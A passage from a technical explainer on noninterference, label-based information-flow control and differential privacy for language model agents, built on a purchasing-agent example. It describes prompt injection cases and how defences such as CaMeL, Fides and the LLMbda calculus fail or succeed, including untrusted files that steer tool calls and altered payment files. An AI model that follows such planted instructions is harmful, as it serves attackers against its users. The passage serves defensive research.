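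Their definition instead requires that the two sets of probabilities could become equal if the unfinished runs finished in some suitable way. Formally, there must be a third set of probabilities that is at least as large as both for every output and adds up to no more than 1. Here, 60% and 40% meet this condition. The agent from earlier sections always finishes, and it bids high 60% of the time with the report and 30% without it. It fails because the third set would need at least 60% for high bids and 70% for low ones, which adds up to 130%.

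Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the leak. The distance between the two sets of probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences, counting only finished runs) is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. The agent that sometimes hangs reaches this limit, since the distance is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 and the average of 0 and 0.2 is also 0.1. If both versions always finish, the limit is zero and the definition becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference.

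### Interference is causal effect

Tschantz and colleagues prove that probabilistic interference is equivalent to a causal effect with the other inputs held fixed. Their proof turns the system into a structural causal model. For each moment, the model has one variable for the protected input, one for the other inputs and one for what the observer sees. The equation for what the observer sees is the system's own rule for calculating that output from the inputs so far, including any random choices.

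In this model, setting an input by intervention is the same as feeding that input to the system, so interference is the same as a causal effect of the protected inputs on the observer's outputs. Both mean that, for some fixed sequence of other inputs, two sequences of protected inputs give the observer different output distributions.

The result lets researchers use randomised experiments to look for interference, as a medical trial looks for the effect of a drug. But Tschantz and colleagues also prove that an outsider who can't reset the system can never be certain whether there is interference.

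The words "some fixed sequence of other inputs" also mean that the agent fails when a newspaper in its context carries the same forecast. Deleting the report then leaves the bid at $110, but noninterference must hold for every combination of other inputs, including one with no newspaper, where the report raises the bid from $100 to $110. The agent also fails in the preemption case, where it opens the newspaper only if it has no forecast yet. But it passes if the employer's software always cancels the report's effect exactly, as long as the software counts as part of the system.

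A drawback of this strictness is that a failure does not show that the report changed a particular bid. Noninterference is a property of the agent, so a failure shows only that the report could change some bid in some circumstances. An agent can fail because of a combination of inputs that will never occur in practice.

### Permitted leaks

Critics often object that useful programs almost always violate noninterference. A password check has to give different answers for right and wrong guesses, so its output depends on the secret password. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but noninterference forbids revealing any information about the password. The purchasing agent has the same problem. To decide sensibly whether to buy the report, it has to let the report affect its decision, which the vendor sees.

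The usual remedy is declassification, an explicit exception that lets some protected information out. The corresponding exception for untrusted data is endorsement. Garby and colleagues prove that in their programming language, endorsing an untrusted value weakens the guarantee about untrusted data but not the guarantee about secrets.

Such an exception was hard to state correctly. Rushby considers a policy under which top secret information may reach confidential users only through a trusted "downgrader". The original definition requires that confidential users see no difference when every command by top secret users is purged from the history. The downgrader could then never release anything that depended on those commands, although that is its purpose. Goguen and Meseguer's first paper offered a conditional form of noninterference for such cases, but Rushby reports that it was incorrect.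 Haigh and Young later found a definition that works, which keeps a top secret command in the history if the downgrader acts after it. Rushby argues that their theorem for verifying that a system meets this definition was also wrong, and gives a replacement with a machine-checked proof.

This definition restricts the routes information can take, but not what information passes along them. Rushby's other example is a device that encrypts the body of each message but sends the header through a bypass, because the network has to read the header. The policy ensures that information leaves only through the encryption unit or the bypass. It does not stop the bypass from sending the whole message unencrypted, and Rushby treats what these components must do as a separate problem. In *Report on safe information release*, Askarov, Barthe and colleagues call declassification essential in practice and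 say the main challenge is to distinguish intended releases from unintended leaks.

Repeated releases can together reveal a secret, even if each one is permitted. For example, a program that is allowed to reveal whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is correct can reveal the PIN in at most 10,000 guesses. A released value can also cause problems by affecting something else. Suppose the purchasing agent buys reports that forecast a surplus and declines reports that forecast a shortage. Its record of declining a report then reveals that the report forecast a shortage. An exception that lets the vendor see the decision must not also let the decision affect the bid.

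### Secure parts that form an insecure whole

Noninterference can also fail when we combine two programs that each satisfy it. Sabelfeld and Myers give an example with two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and share variables. In a version adapted to the purchasing agent, the threads share a labelled variable `x`. The first thread sets `x` to 0 and then copies `x` into the bid. It is safe by itself because the bid is always 0. The second thread copies the report's forecast price into `x`, and is safe by itself because it never writes to the bid. But if the second thread runs between the two steps of the first, the forecast price becomes the bid.

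The program-counter checker would have rejected the first thread, because it copies a labelled variable into an unlabelled one. The checker's extra strictness helps here by excluding some programs that are safe only when run alone, but it can't prevent every leak between threads. Suppose one thread does a long calculation if the report forecasts a shortage, then sets the bid high regardless of the forecast. The other thread does a medium-length calculation, then sets the bid low. The checker accepts both, since neither changes the bid inside a branch that depends on the report. When they run side by side, the thread that finishes last determines the bid, so the bid is likely to be high if the report forecasts a shortage and low if it doesn't.

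## Noninterference for language model agents

The two threads leaked the forecast because they shared a variable. The steps of a language model agent all share its context. Each model call reads the whole context, and most calls add to it.

### Why one model call mixes everything it reads

A checker can't trace a sentence through a language model the way it traces a variable through a program, line by line. To produce a token, the model scores the earlier tokens, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the tokens according to those weights. Two earlier tokens with equal scores each get a weight of 1/2. Adding a third with the same score reduces each weight to 1/3, and even a third token whose score is lower by 5 gets about 0.3% of the total. Adding the market report to the context can therefore shift the probability of every later token, including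 those in the bid.

Exact noninterference requires the same output distribution for every possible report, so a report that changes the chance of a high bid from 0.6 to 0.6001 violates it. Nothing in the model's design prevents such changes.

Marking the report as mere data doesn't prevent them either. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, point out that boundary markers add tokens to the context but don't force the attention weights between trusted and untrusted text to zero. They tested two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on questions about one customer while another customer's secret code was in the context. The models revealed the code in 3 of 16 runs with no defence, in 9 of 16 with boundary markers, and in none when a filter removed the code beforehand. Sixteen runs are too few to show that markers make leaks more likely, but they show that markers can fail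 badly.

The safe rule is to label a model's output with the *join*, or combination, of the labels of everything in its context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways to combine labels. Text derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and text derived from both public and secret data is secret. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both.

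Such a label means that the report *may* have influenced the output, so the only possible error is labeling an output that the report did not influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests softer labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These could be more accurate, but a low estimate would not establish noninterference.

### How one report labels a whole run

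Suppose the purchasing agent does all its work in one context. Its software labels everything that may depend on the report, and a policy forbids sending a labelled bid.

| Step | What the agent does | Report label? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the purchase order | No |
| 2 | Looks up the public price | No |
| 3 | Reads the vendor's report | Yes |
| 4 | Declines to buy it | Yes |
| 5 | Writes "supply looks tight" in its memory file | Yes |
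| 6 | Looks up the public price again | Yes |
| 7 | Asks a second supplier for a quote | Yes |
| 8 | Summarises the conversation so far | Yes |
| 9 | Works out a bid | Yes |
| 10 | Tries to send the bid | Yes, so the policy blocks it |

Only steps 3 and 4 needed the report, but the label covers eight steps out of ten. The label applies to step 6, even though the public price is the same for everyone, because the agent decided to look it up again after reading the report and might not have done so otherwise. Deleting the report after step 4 would not make the later steps safe, because the agent's message declining the report would still be in the context.

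Microsoft's toolkit for building agents has the same problem. According to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026), once untrusted text enters the context, everything later in the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied label creep by simulating groups of agents on thousands of randomly generated tasks, without running any language model. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. For the steps above, that share is 0.8 if each step counts as a tool call. Dividing a task among more agents reduced the loss, because each agent has its own context. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced it. But more agents meant more connections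 to monitor, and labels still spread when every agent could send its results directly to the agents that needed them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't replace declassification.

### A planner that never reads the report

Another approach is to keep the report out of the context in which the agent plans its bid. Developers usually do this to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a document for an agent to follow. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the data and returns values but can't call tools.

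The privileged model prompts the quarantined model to judge whether the market report is worth the fee. The answer goes into a variable, and the privileged model receives only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to a tool that replies to the vendor, then calculate the bid in a context that contains neither the report nor the answer.

CaMeL, the label-based defence whose flaw came up in the last section, extends this design. Its privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy before each tool call. These checks matter because an agent can take exactly the actions its user intended and still send money to an account that an attacker chose (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*).

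A plan can also let untrusted data control the agent. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks off and asked it to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a loop with a case for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used, even though the privileged model had never read the file.

The quarantined model can keep some of its tools. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subordinate agent that has read untrusted data can still make the tool calls that its labels allow.

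### Fides and its exceptions

Fides, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2025, lets the planner choose when to look at hidden data. Kolluri and colleagues, who built a later agent on top of it, explain how it works:

1. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or inspect it. Inspecting it puts the contents into the planner's context, which then takes on their label.
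3. Before each tool call, Fides compares the labels of the context and the arguments with the tool's policy, and blocks calls that break it.

Two policies cover most cases. The first allows an important action only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Under the first policy, a purchasing agent that inspects the report then needs someone's approval to send a bid, while one that leaves the report in its variable does not.

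The formal guarantee for secrets is weaker than noninterference. Garby and colleagues explain that it is a form of *explicit secrecy*, which restricts where secret data can go but does not limit what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent asks a second supplier for a quote only if the employer's secret maximum price is above $105. The request contains no secret data, but a supplier who knows this rule and receives the request learns that the maximum is above $105. The guarantee also assumes that the language model is deterministic.

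Fides has an optional exception for small values, such as a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. A policy can accept such a value from an untrusted source because its possible influence is limited. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, since a single "yes" can't contain instructions. But it is a poor fit for the market report, where a yes-or-no answer to "Does the report forecast a shortage?" is enough to move the bid from $100 to $110. Garby and colleagues add that an auditor can't tell from one run whether a value that passed through the exception was a harmless release or a leak. The Fides researchers left the exception off in their tests.

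Fides also depends on correct labels. Microsoft has released it as an experimental feature of its toolkit, which treats the output of unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that fetches the vendor's report, the agent can use the report freely.

### The LLMbda calculus

CaMeL and Fides build the separation between two models into the agent's architecture. Garby and colleagues instead let programmers write it themselves, in a small formal language called the LLMbda calculus. Every value in the language has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Four operations act on the conversation:

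- `send` adds a message and raises the conversation's label to cover the label of the message.
- `recv` draws a reply from the model, given the whole conversation. If the reply is code, the program runs it, and everything the code computes carries at least the conversation's label.
- `fork` saves the conversation, runs some code and then restores the saved version. Only the result of the code survives, along with its label.
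- `clear` empties the conversation. The new label depends only on whether reaching this line depended on labelled data.

In simplified notation, the purchasing agent could be:

```
worth_it = fork (clear; send report; send "Is this worth the fee?"; recv)
send "What should we bid for aluminium?"
bid = recv
```

On the first line, the program queries the model about the report in a temporary conversation, which it then discards. `worth_it` carries the report's label, but the main conversation never contained the report, so `bid` has no label. Without `fork`, the report would still be in the conversation on the last line, and `bid` would carry the report's label.

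The conversation can leak through a branch, just as a variable can. Suppose the programmer adds this line before asking for the bid:

```
if worth_it: send "The vendor's report is useful."
```

If `worth_it` is false, the message is missing and the conversation stays unlabelled, so the model's next reply could depend on the report without carrying the report's label. To prevent this, the calculus applies the no-sensitive-upgrade check from the last section and stops the program when a labelled branch tries to write to an unlabelled conversation. If the conversation already had the label before the branch, the program could continue, since the label would be the same either way.

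The main theorem is that every program in the calculus satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, as defined in the last section. This includes programs that run code written by the model during the run. To construct the third set of probabilities that the definition requires, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running any program. It skips a calculation as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see, and puts an empty value in its place. Three facts complete the proof:

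1. The skipping version gives the same probabilities whatever the protected data are.
2. It produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real program does.
3. Its probabilities add up to no more than 1.

The last section's limit on the leak, which is the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, therefore applies to every program in the calculus. A strict policy can raise this limit, because a run that the policy stops counts as unfinished.

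The calculus also has an `endorse` operation, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the agent endorses the category and uses it as the subject of its reply. With eight categories, the sender of the email can influence the subject by at most 3 bits. Endorsement leaves the guarantee about secrets intact, as the last section noted, but it does not protect against misuse of the endorsed value. If the purchasing agent endorses `worth_it` so that it can reply to the vendor, the programmer has to make sure the endorsed copy does not affect the bid.

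### What the computer-checked proof covers

Garby and colleagues wrote the calculus and its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also used Lean to write the interpreter, the program that stores the conversations, tracks the labels and calls the language model. The theorems therefore apply to the software that runs the agent.

The proof does not cover the model itself, which the theorems represent as an *oracle*, a function that supplies a reply for each call and conversation. A further theorem shows that the interpreter's results follow the distribution in the formal definition if each reply is an independent random draw whose probabilities depend only on the conversation. The proof does not assume that the model is honest, competent or able to resist planted instructions.

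This assumption about the replies could fail in practice. If the company hosting the model kept a memory across conversations, the report could affect a reply in a conversation that never contained it, and no label would record this. Developers also have to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools. Garby and colleagues also list as a limitation that their model treats all data sources as part of the program. If the agent mentions the shortage to a supplier, the supplier's next quote carries the report's label only if someone has arranged for that.

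### Results on banking tasks

To test the calculus, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori and ran it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work with planted instructions. Randori writes a program for each task and retries if the program fails. Error messages from a real attempt could carry untrusted data into the next one, so Randori tests and revises the program on artificial data before running the finished version on the real account.

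Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, which covered 16 tasks, nine attacks on each, three models and three repetitions. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had changed the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish the altered file from an honest one, so they could prevent this attack only by forbidding payments based on any file. In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attack needed actions that would never appear in a plan written before the agent read the data. The dual-LLM design generally defeats those attacks without labels.

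Without attacks, Randori completed 75% of task runs with GPT-5.2 and 65% with MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL with its policy checks off completed 67% and 71%, respectively. The margins of error were around 20 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish the two systems' completion rates. Part of Randori's usefulness came from endorsement, which lets untrusted data affect its actions. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 63% with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

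### Allowing some influence

An agent can resist every attack in a benchmark and still let the report change its bid. AgentDojo checks whether an attacker achieved a particular goal, while noninterference forbids any effect on what the observer sees. Alpay and Alpay propose a definition that falls between the two. It has three parts:

- a bad event, such as revealing a secret or taking a forbidden action
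- a *permitted leakage* function, which specifies what the agent may learn from an untrusted document
- a tolerance ε.

An agent meets the definition if replacing a harmless document with one written by an attacker changes the probability of the bad event by at most ε, provided the permitted leakage is the same for both documents. The bound must hold for every attacker with realistic computing power, on average over a given range of tasks.

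This definition considers only a bad event chosen in advance, so the result depends on which event is chosen. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to learn only whether a report is worth its fee, and the bad event is a high bid. Two reports are equally worth buying, but one forecasts a shortage and the other a surplus. With the figures from earlier, the chance of a high bid is 0.6 for the first report and 0.1 for the second, so the agent fails at any tolerance below 0.5. If the bad event is instead a payment to an unapproved account, the same agent may pass even with ε = 0. Total variation distance would reflect the difference in bids in both cases because it considers every event.

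Their tests are even narrower. They count only exact copies of a secret code or a forbidden command, so a model that paraphrased a secret would pass.

### Agents that keep what they learned

An agent often works for the same user over days or weeks. The purchasing agent might write a note on Monday that "supply looks tight" and then bid on Tuesday. Giving it a new context on Tuesday won't isolate the bid from Monday's inputs if it reads the note before bidding.

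Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this situation. For each request, a planner writes a complete plan before the agent uses any tool. A checker then traces the labels through the plan, including both sides of every branch, and rejects the plan if it breaks a policy. SPA saves results, with their labels, for later requests. For a new request, the planner receives a description of each saved result (its format, purpose and meaning) but not the contents. SPA loads the contents only when the plan runs, and they keep their original label. On Tuesday, the planner could receive a description of a note about aluminium supply, but the checker would reject a plan that used the note to set the bid.

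*APPA* (2026) deals with label creep in long runs by a method similar to `fork`. If a call would restrict an agent's later actions, the agent can make that call in a separate branch, so that the new label applies to the branch and not to the main run.

To test SPA, Girrens and Wang split the 97 AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without label checks and 0.2% with them. There were few successful attacks for the checks to prevent, partly because the plan was fixed before the agent read anything new. Even when the planner could see the saved contents, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks were not designed to stay in memory and take effect during a later request, so these results provide little evidence about delayed attacks.

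### Do the guarantees cost too much?

The main objection to these systems is that they prevent agents from doing useful work, and the measured drops in task completion are large. This table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack.

| System and tasks | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Slack messaging | 71% | 38% |
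| SPA, single requests | 53% | 29% |
| SPA, sequences of requests | 63% | 35% |

Garby and colleagues report the first two rows, and Girrens and Wang the other two. In each case, the agent failed nearly half of the tasks it could complete without the checks. *AgentSys* (2026) similarly found that CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that these comparisons are unfair because, in practice, an agent without such checks often has to ask a person before every important action. They therefore counted the tasks that agents could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24% of tasks alone. Adding label checks raised this to 36%, since the agent had to ask only when an action broke a policy. Fides finished 50%, and Prudentia, a version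 of Fides that tells the planner about the labels and policies, finished 59%.

This reply is good if the alternative is constant approval, but weaker if users would let the agent act without asking. The count of approvals also assumes that people would approve every request on tasks the agent completes. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start to approve them without looking. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. Endorsing the market report would defeat the purpose, because the report could then influence the bid.

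Much of the loss in usefulness comes from tasks that need untrusted data to determine an important action, such as paying the amount stated on an invoice. No agent can complete these tasks while keeping the data from affecting the action. When the task doesn't depend on the data, the loss can disappear. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark where agents comment or vote on web pages that contain planted instructions. Prudentia blocked every attack, never needed approval, and completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent.

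Setting the aluminium bid is one of the tasks where enforcing noninterference limits the agent less, because the terms of the trial already forbid it from using the report to set the bid. A planner that never sees the report therefore loses no information it was allowed to use. Only the decision to buy still requires declassifying information from the report.

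## Differential privacy: a limit on influence

A purchasing agent can do without one unpaid report, but it may need to study a thousand reports that its employer has licensed to set its bids. Noninterference would prevent any of these reports from affecting the bid, so the agent could learn nothing from them. Differential privacy lets each record affect the output slightly, up to a numerical limit. Researchers devised it for statistics about people, which are useless unless they depend on people's answers but may do harm if they reveal any one person's answer.

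### What ε and δ allow

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A system M that makes random choices is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

The definition is called *pure* if δ is zero and *approximate* otherwise. Either dataset can be D, so the definition limits how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise.

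ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the ratio is at most e, or about 2.72, so changing one record can raise a 1% probability to at most about 2.7%. It can raise a 60% probability to at most about 85%, because the 40% chance that the outcome doesn't happen can't fall below 40% ÷ 2.72, or about 15%.

Differential privacy therefore limits the total variation distance between the output distributions for two neighbouring datasets, D and D′. Suppose an observer sees one output and guesses which dataset produced it. Let α and β be the chances of a wrong guess when the true dataset is D and D′, respectively. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of private document retrieval, gives constraints that hold for any way of guessing, which for δ = 0 are α + e^ε β ≥ 1 and e^ε α + β ≥ 1. Adding them gives α + β ≥ 2/(e^ε + 1). The distance is 1 minus the smallest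 possible value of α + β, so it is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 1 this limit is about 0.46, so if both datasets are equally likely before the output is seen, the observer guesses correctly at most 73% of the time.

Capping only the distance at 0.46 would be much weaker, because an outcome could still go from impossible to 46% likely. Under pure differential privacy, changing one record can never make an impossible outcome possible.

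The slack δ allows this with probability up to δ. A system that usually ignores the data but publishes one record in full with probability δ meets the definition, so δ is normally tiny, such as 0.00001. Zhang applies this to systems that show their sources. An identifiable report can't appear in the output if it was never in the dataset, so a private system can display it with probability at most δ, however large ε is. An agent that always attaches the report it relied on therefore has no guarantee.

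The value of ε also depends on what counts as a neighbour. In the earlier example, the agent bid high with probability 0.6 after reading a report of a shortage, 0.1 after a report of a surplus and 0.3 with no report. If removing a report produces a neighbour, the largest ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If swapping one report for another produces a neighbour, the largest ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, and ε is about 1.8. Zhang found both conventions among systems that report their ε values as if they were comparable.

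### Why the limit can't be zero

If ε and δ are both zero, neighbouring datasets must give identical output distributions. Tschantz, Sen and Datta observe that this is the same as noninterference, so exact non-influence is the extreme case of differential privacy.

It is also useless for learning from data. The doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that we can turn any dataset into any other by changing one record at a time, so if no single change affects the output distribution, that distribution is the same for every dataset. The agent would bid the same way whether all thousand reports forecast a shortage or none did. Ordinary noninterference avoids this problem because it protects only some inputs and lets the others affect the output, whereas differential privacy protects every record.

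With a positive ε, small effects can add up along the chain. Suppose the agent wants to know how many of the thousand reports forecast a shortage. Changing one report changes the count by at most 1. A standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. At ε = 0.1, the average size of the error is 10. If the true count is 640, the agent may see 633 or 652, and either shows that most reports forecast a shortage. No single report changes the probability of any result by more than a factor of 1.11. If the dataset held only one report, the same noise would hide the answer.

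### Processing, groups and repetition

Three properties make the definition practical.

**Processing can't weaken the guarantee**, as long as no later step reads the original reports again. If the agent sets its bid from the noisy count, the bid is high exactly when the count is one of those that lead to a high bid. The definition already covers every set of counts, so it covers the bid. It also covers any memo, memory file or message to a supplier that the agent produces from the count. Most attempts to delete an input after the fact fail to remove such derived content.

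**The bound grows with the number of records changed.** If one vendor wrote m of the reports, replacing all of them can multiply a probability by up to e^(mε), so the bound for the vendor is mε. For twenty reports at ε = 0.1 each, the bound is 2, which allows a factor of 7.4. In Zhang's example, a patient has twenty documents in a clinical collection. At ε = 10 per document, the bound for the patient is 200, which excludes practically nothing. The slack, δ, grows even faster. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 per document, the δ for two documents is about 2.2, and any δ of 1 or more excludes nothing.

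**The bounds for separate releases add up.** A system that makes 100 releases from the same data at ε = 0.1 each is differentially private with ε = 10 for the whole series, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. That is a weak guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000. *Advanced composition* gives a better bound in exchange for a little slack, δ′. For T releases, the total is at most

Tε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)).

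With T = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 4.80, so the total is about 5.9 and the factor is still about 350. The improvement comes from cancellation between outputs that are more likely with the record and outputs that are more likely without it. The evidence therefore behaves like a random walk and usually grows with the square root of the number of releases.

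A hundred releases is not many for a language model, because each token of an answer can count as one. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as a release and uses this formula to divide a privacy budget among them. Advanced composition stops helping once ε per release reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), because the formula's first term alone is then at least as large as the simple sum. Zhang calculates that for 100 answers at ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 each, even the best possible general formula improves on the simple total of 1,000 by less than 0.0001.

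*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls accounting for the budget over an agent's whole session an open problem. Zhang describes two partial remedies. One gives each document its own budget and withdraws the document when that budget runs out, so the most useful documents become unavailable first. The other uses the budget once, to make an artificial copy of the collection. The agent can then query the copy without limit, because processing the copy uses no more of the budget, but it can't recover anything the copy failed to preserve.

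### When other people's records reveal yours

Critics have argued since 2011 that differential privacy implicitly assumes that records are unrelated. In the earlier genetic disease survey, Byron may have inherited his mother Ada's condition. The result then reflects her condition through both their records and can reveal twice as much about her, measured in ε. At ε = 1, her condition can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 7.4 instead of 2.7.

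Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who started this line of criticism, thought a privacy definition should hide all evidence that someone took part. In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice and Charlie, who then connect. Deleting Bob's entries leaves that connection in place, although it exists because of him. They concluded that a single record contains all the evidence of a person's participation only if the records are independent. Others went further, writing that differential privacy's guarantee itself depends on independence.

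Tschantz, Sen and Datta reply with the equivalence mentioned earlier: differential privacy limits the effect of *setting* one record, whatever population the data come from, so it needs no assumption of independence. The argument from the definition to this causal limit runs as follows:

1. Fix everyone's record except Ada's. By definition, changing hers changes the probability of an output by at most a factor of e^ε.
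2. The other records are in fact uncertain, so average over their possible values, weighted by how likely each combination is.
3. Setting Ada's record by hand leaves those weights alone, because her survey entry has no effect on anyone else's. The average therefore obeys the same limit.

The third step fails if we *observe* Ada's record instead of setting it. Learning that her entry is positive makes Byron's more likely to be positive too, so the weights change along with the record. An observational version of the guarantee does need either independent records or an attacker who already knows all the other records.

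Both sides accept this mathematics but disagree about what people are entitled to expect. On that question, the history supports the defenders. In the 2006 paper that named differential privacy, Dwork wrote that harmful disclosures may still occur but that "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it". She also proved there that no useful release can rule out every harmful inference by someone with the right background knowledge.

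The critics are right that this does not prevent some real harms. Tschantz, Sen and Datta discuss a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs. If its makers had trained it with differential privacy, each participant could be sure that their own data had almost no effect on it. But anyone with the network and a photograph could still predict the orientation of the person shown, even if that person had refused to take part. Someone worried about this would have to persuade other people to refuse. The causal guarantee helps one person decide whether to contribute a record, but the participants as a group need to know what the release will reveal.

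The causal reading is the right one for a rule about influence, but it covers only the record that someone has chosen to protect. If fifty newsletters copy one vendor's forecast and the agent reads them all, the forecast may have a great deal of influence even though each newsletter has little. To limit the forecast's influence, we have to treat all the copies as one record.

The causal reading is also less safe when researchers relax the definition by assuming that an attacker is uncertain about most of the data. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives an example in which every record appears three times. A system corrects any copy that differs from the other two, then publishes the entire database. Changing one record never changes the output, so the system passes a causal test on data of this kind, although it reveals everything. The system fails the original definition, which must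 hold for all datasets, including those without triplicates.

### What counts as a record for an agent

A survey usually has one row per person, but the prompts, files, search results and messages an agent receives are not marked as records. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) treats the dataset an agent can consult as the database and requires each message to be private for every possible prompt. The guarantee therefore covers the records in the dataset but not the prompt. If someone pastes the market report into the prompt, the guarantee does not limit the report's influence.

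Other choices of what to protect lead to very different guarantees. *PriTabICL* (2026) protects one row of a table together with its label. Most of the retrieval systems in Zhang's survey protect one document, and a developer who splits documents into passages might protect one passage. Suppose the purchasing agent's software splits each report into ten passages and guarantees ε = 1 for each. The bound is then 10 for the whole report and 50 for a vendor with five reports.

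### Many examples in one prompt

Differential privacy suits an agent best when the agent learns a pattern from many similar items. With *in-context learning*, the prompt includes solved examples, and the model applies their pattern to a new case without any change to its weights. The examples may be private, such as earlier customers' complaints and the replies to them.

A common method splits the examples into groups, runs the model once on each group, and takes a noisy vote. Each example can change only one vote. Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, choose the examples most similar to the new case and track a separate privacy budget for each. With ten groups of four examples, accuracy on a question-sorting task dropped as ε approached 0.5. At that level the noise scale was about 10, as large as the number of votes.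 More groups would help but would require more model calls.

A vote doesn't record how confident the model was. Romijnders and colleagues instead run the model once per example and cap the scores that each run gives to the possible next tokens. They then add up the scores for each token and draw one at random, favouring tokens with high totals. Their method was over 30 percentage points more accurate than earlier private methods, averaged over five datasets.

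Longer answers are harder to produce with differential privacy. In *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025), GPT-3.5 answered patients' questions using private and public examples, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.82 at ε = 1, 3.08 at ε = 3 and 3.11 at ε = 8. The same method without privacy scored 3.24, and a plain prompt with four public examples scored 2.75. The private method's gain over the plain prompt at ε = 1 is therefore small, and some of it may not come from the private data, because the method also used public examples that were more similar to the test questions than those in the plain prompt. On word overlap with doctors' real answers, the plain prompt beat the private method even at ε = 8, by 28.3 to 27.0.

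*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) generates long texts that resemble a private collection. For each token, the model calculates scores once without private text and once with each private reference. The program caps the difference each reference makes, averages the capped differences and adds the average to the scores calculated without private text. On hospital discharge summaries, with 31 references per text and δ = 0.000001, the output scored 69.2% for similarity to real summaries at ε = 1 and 75.0% at ε = 10. The model scored 68.6% without private references, so the private data made no clear difference at ε = 1.

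Their formula for the privacy loss shows why numbers matter so much. A token's weight is its probability before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For a text of 500 tokens at temperature 1, references can raise a token's weight by at most about these amounts.

| | One reference | 31 references that agree |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.8% | 30% |
| ε = 10 | 8% | almost tenfold |

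A single reference has almost no influence on the output at ε = 1, however large the batch. But many references that push the output in the same direction can together change what the model writes. When the privacy budget is very small, the output is what the model would have written without the private text. The limit per token tightens as the text gets longer, and *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that this makes it impractical to protect images token by token, because each image takes up hundreds of tokens.

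Differential privacy suits retrieval less well than learning from a batch, because a question often has only a few relevant documents. One system that Zhang surveys answered better than a model with no documents mostly when ε was 10 or more per answer, and another did so from about ε = 2. By simple addition, 100 answers at ε = 2 give a total ε of 200.

### One document that the agent has to use

Now suppose there is only one report, and the agent is supposed to act on it. The right bid is $110 if the report forecasts a shortage and $100 if it forecasts a surplus. Let p be the probability that the agent gets this right, whichever forecast it reads. It then bids high with probability p after a shortage report and 1 − p after a surplus report. If swapping the report counts as changing one record, pure differential privacy requires

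p ≤ e^ε × (1 − p), and therefore p ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

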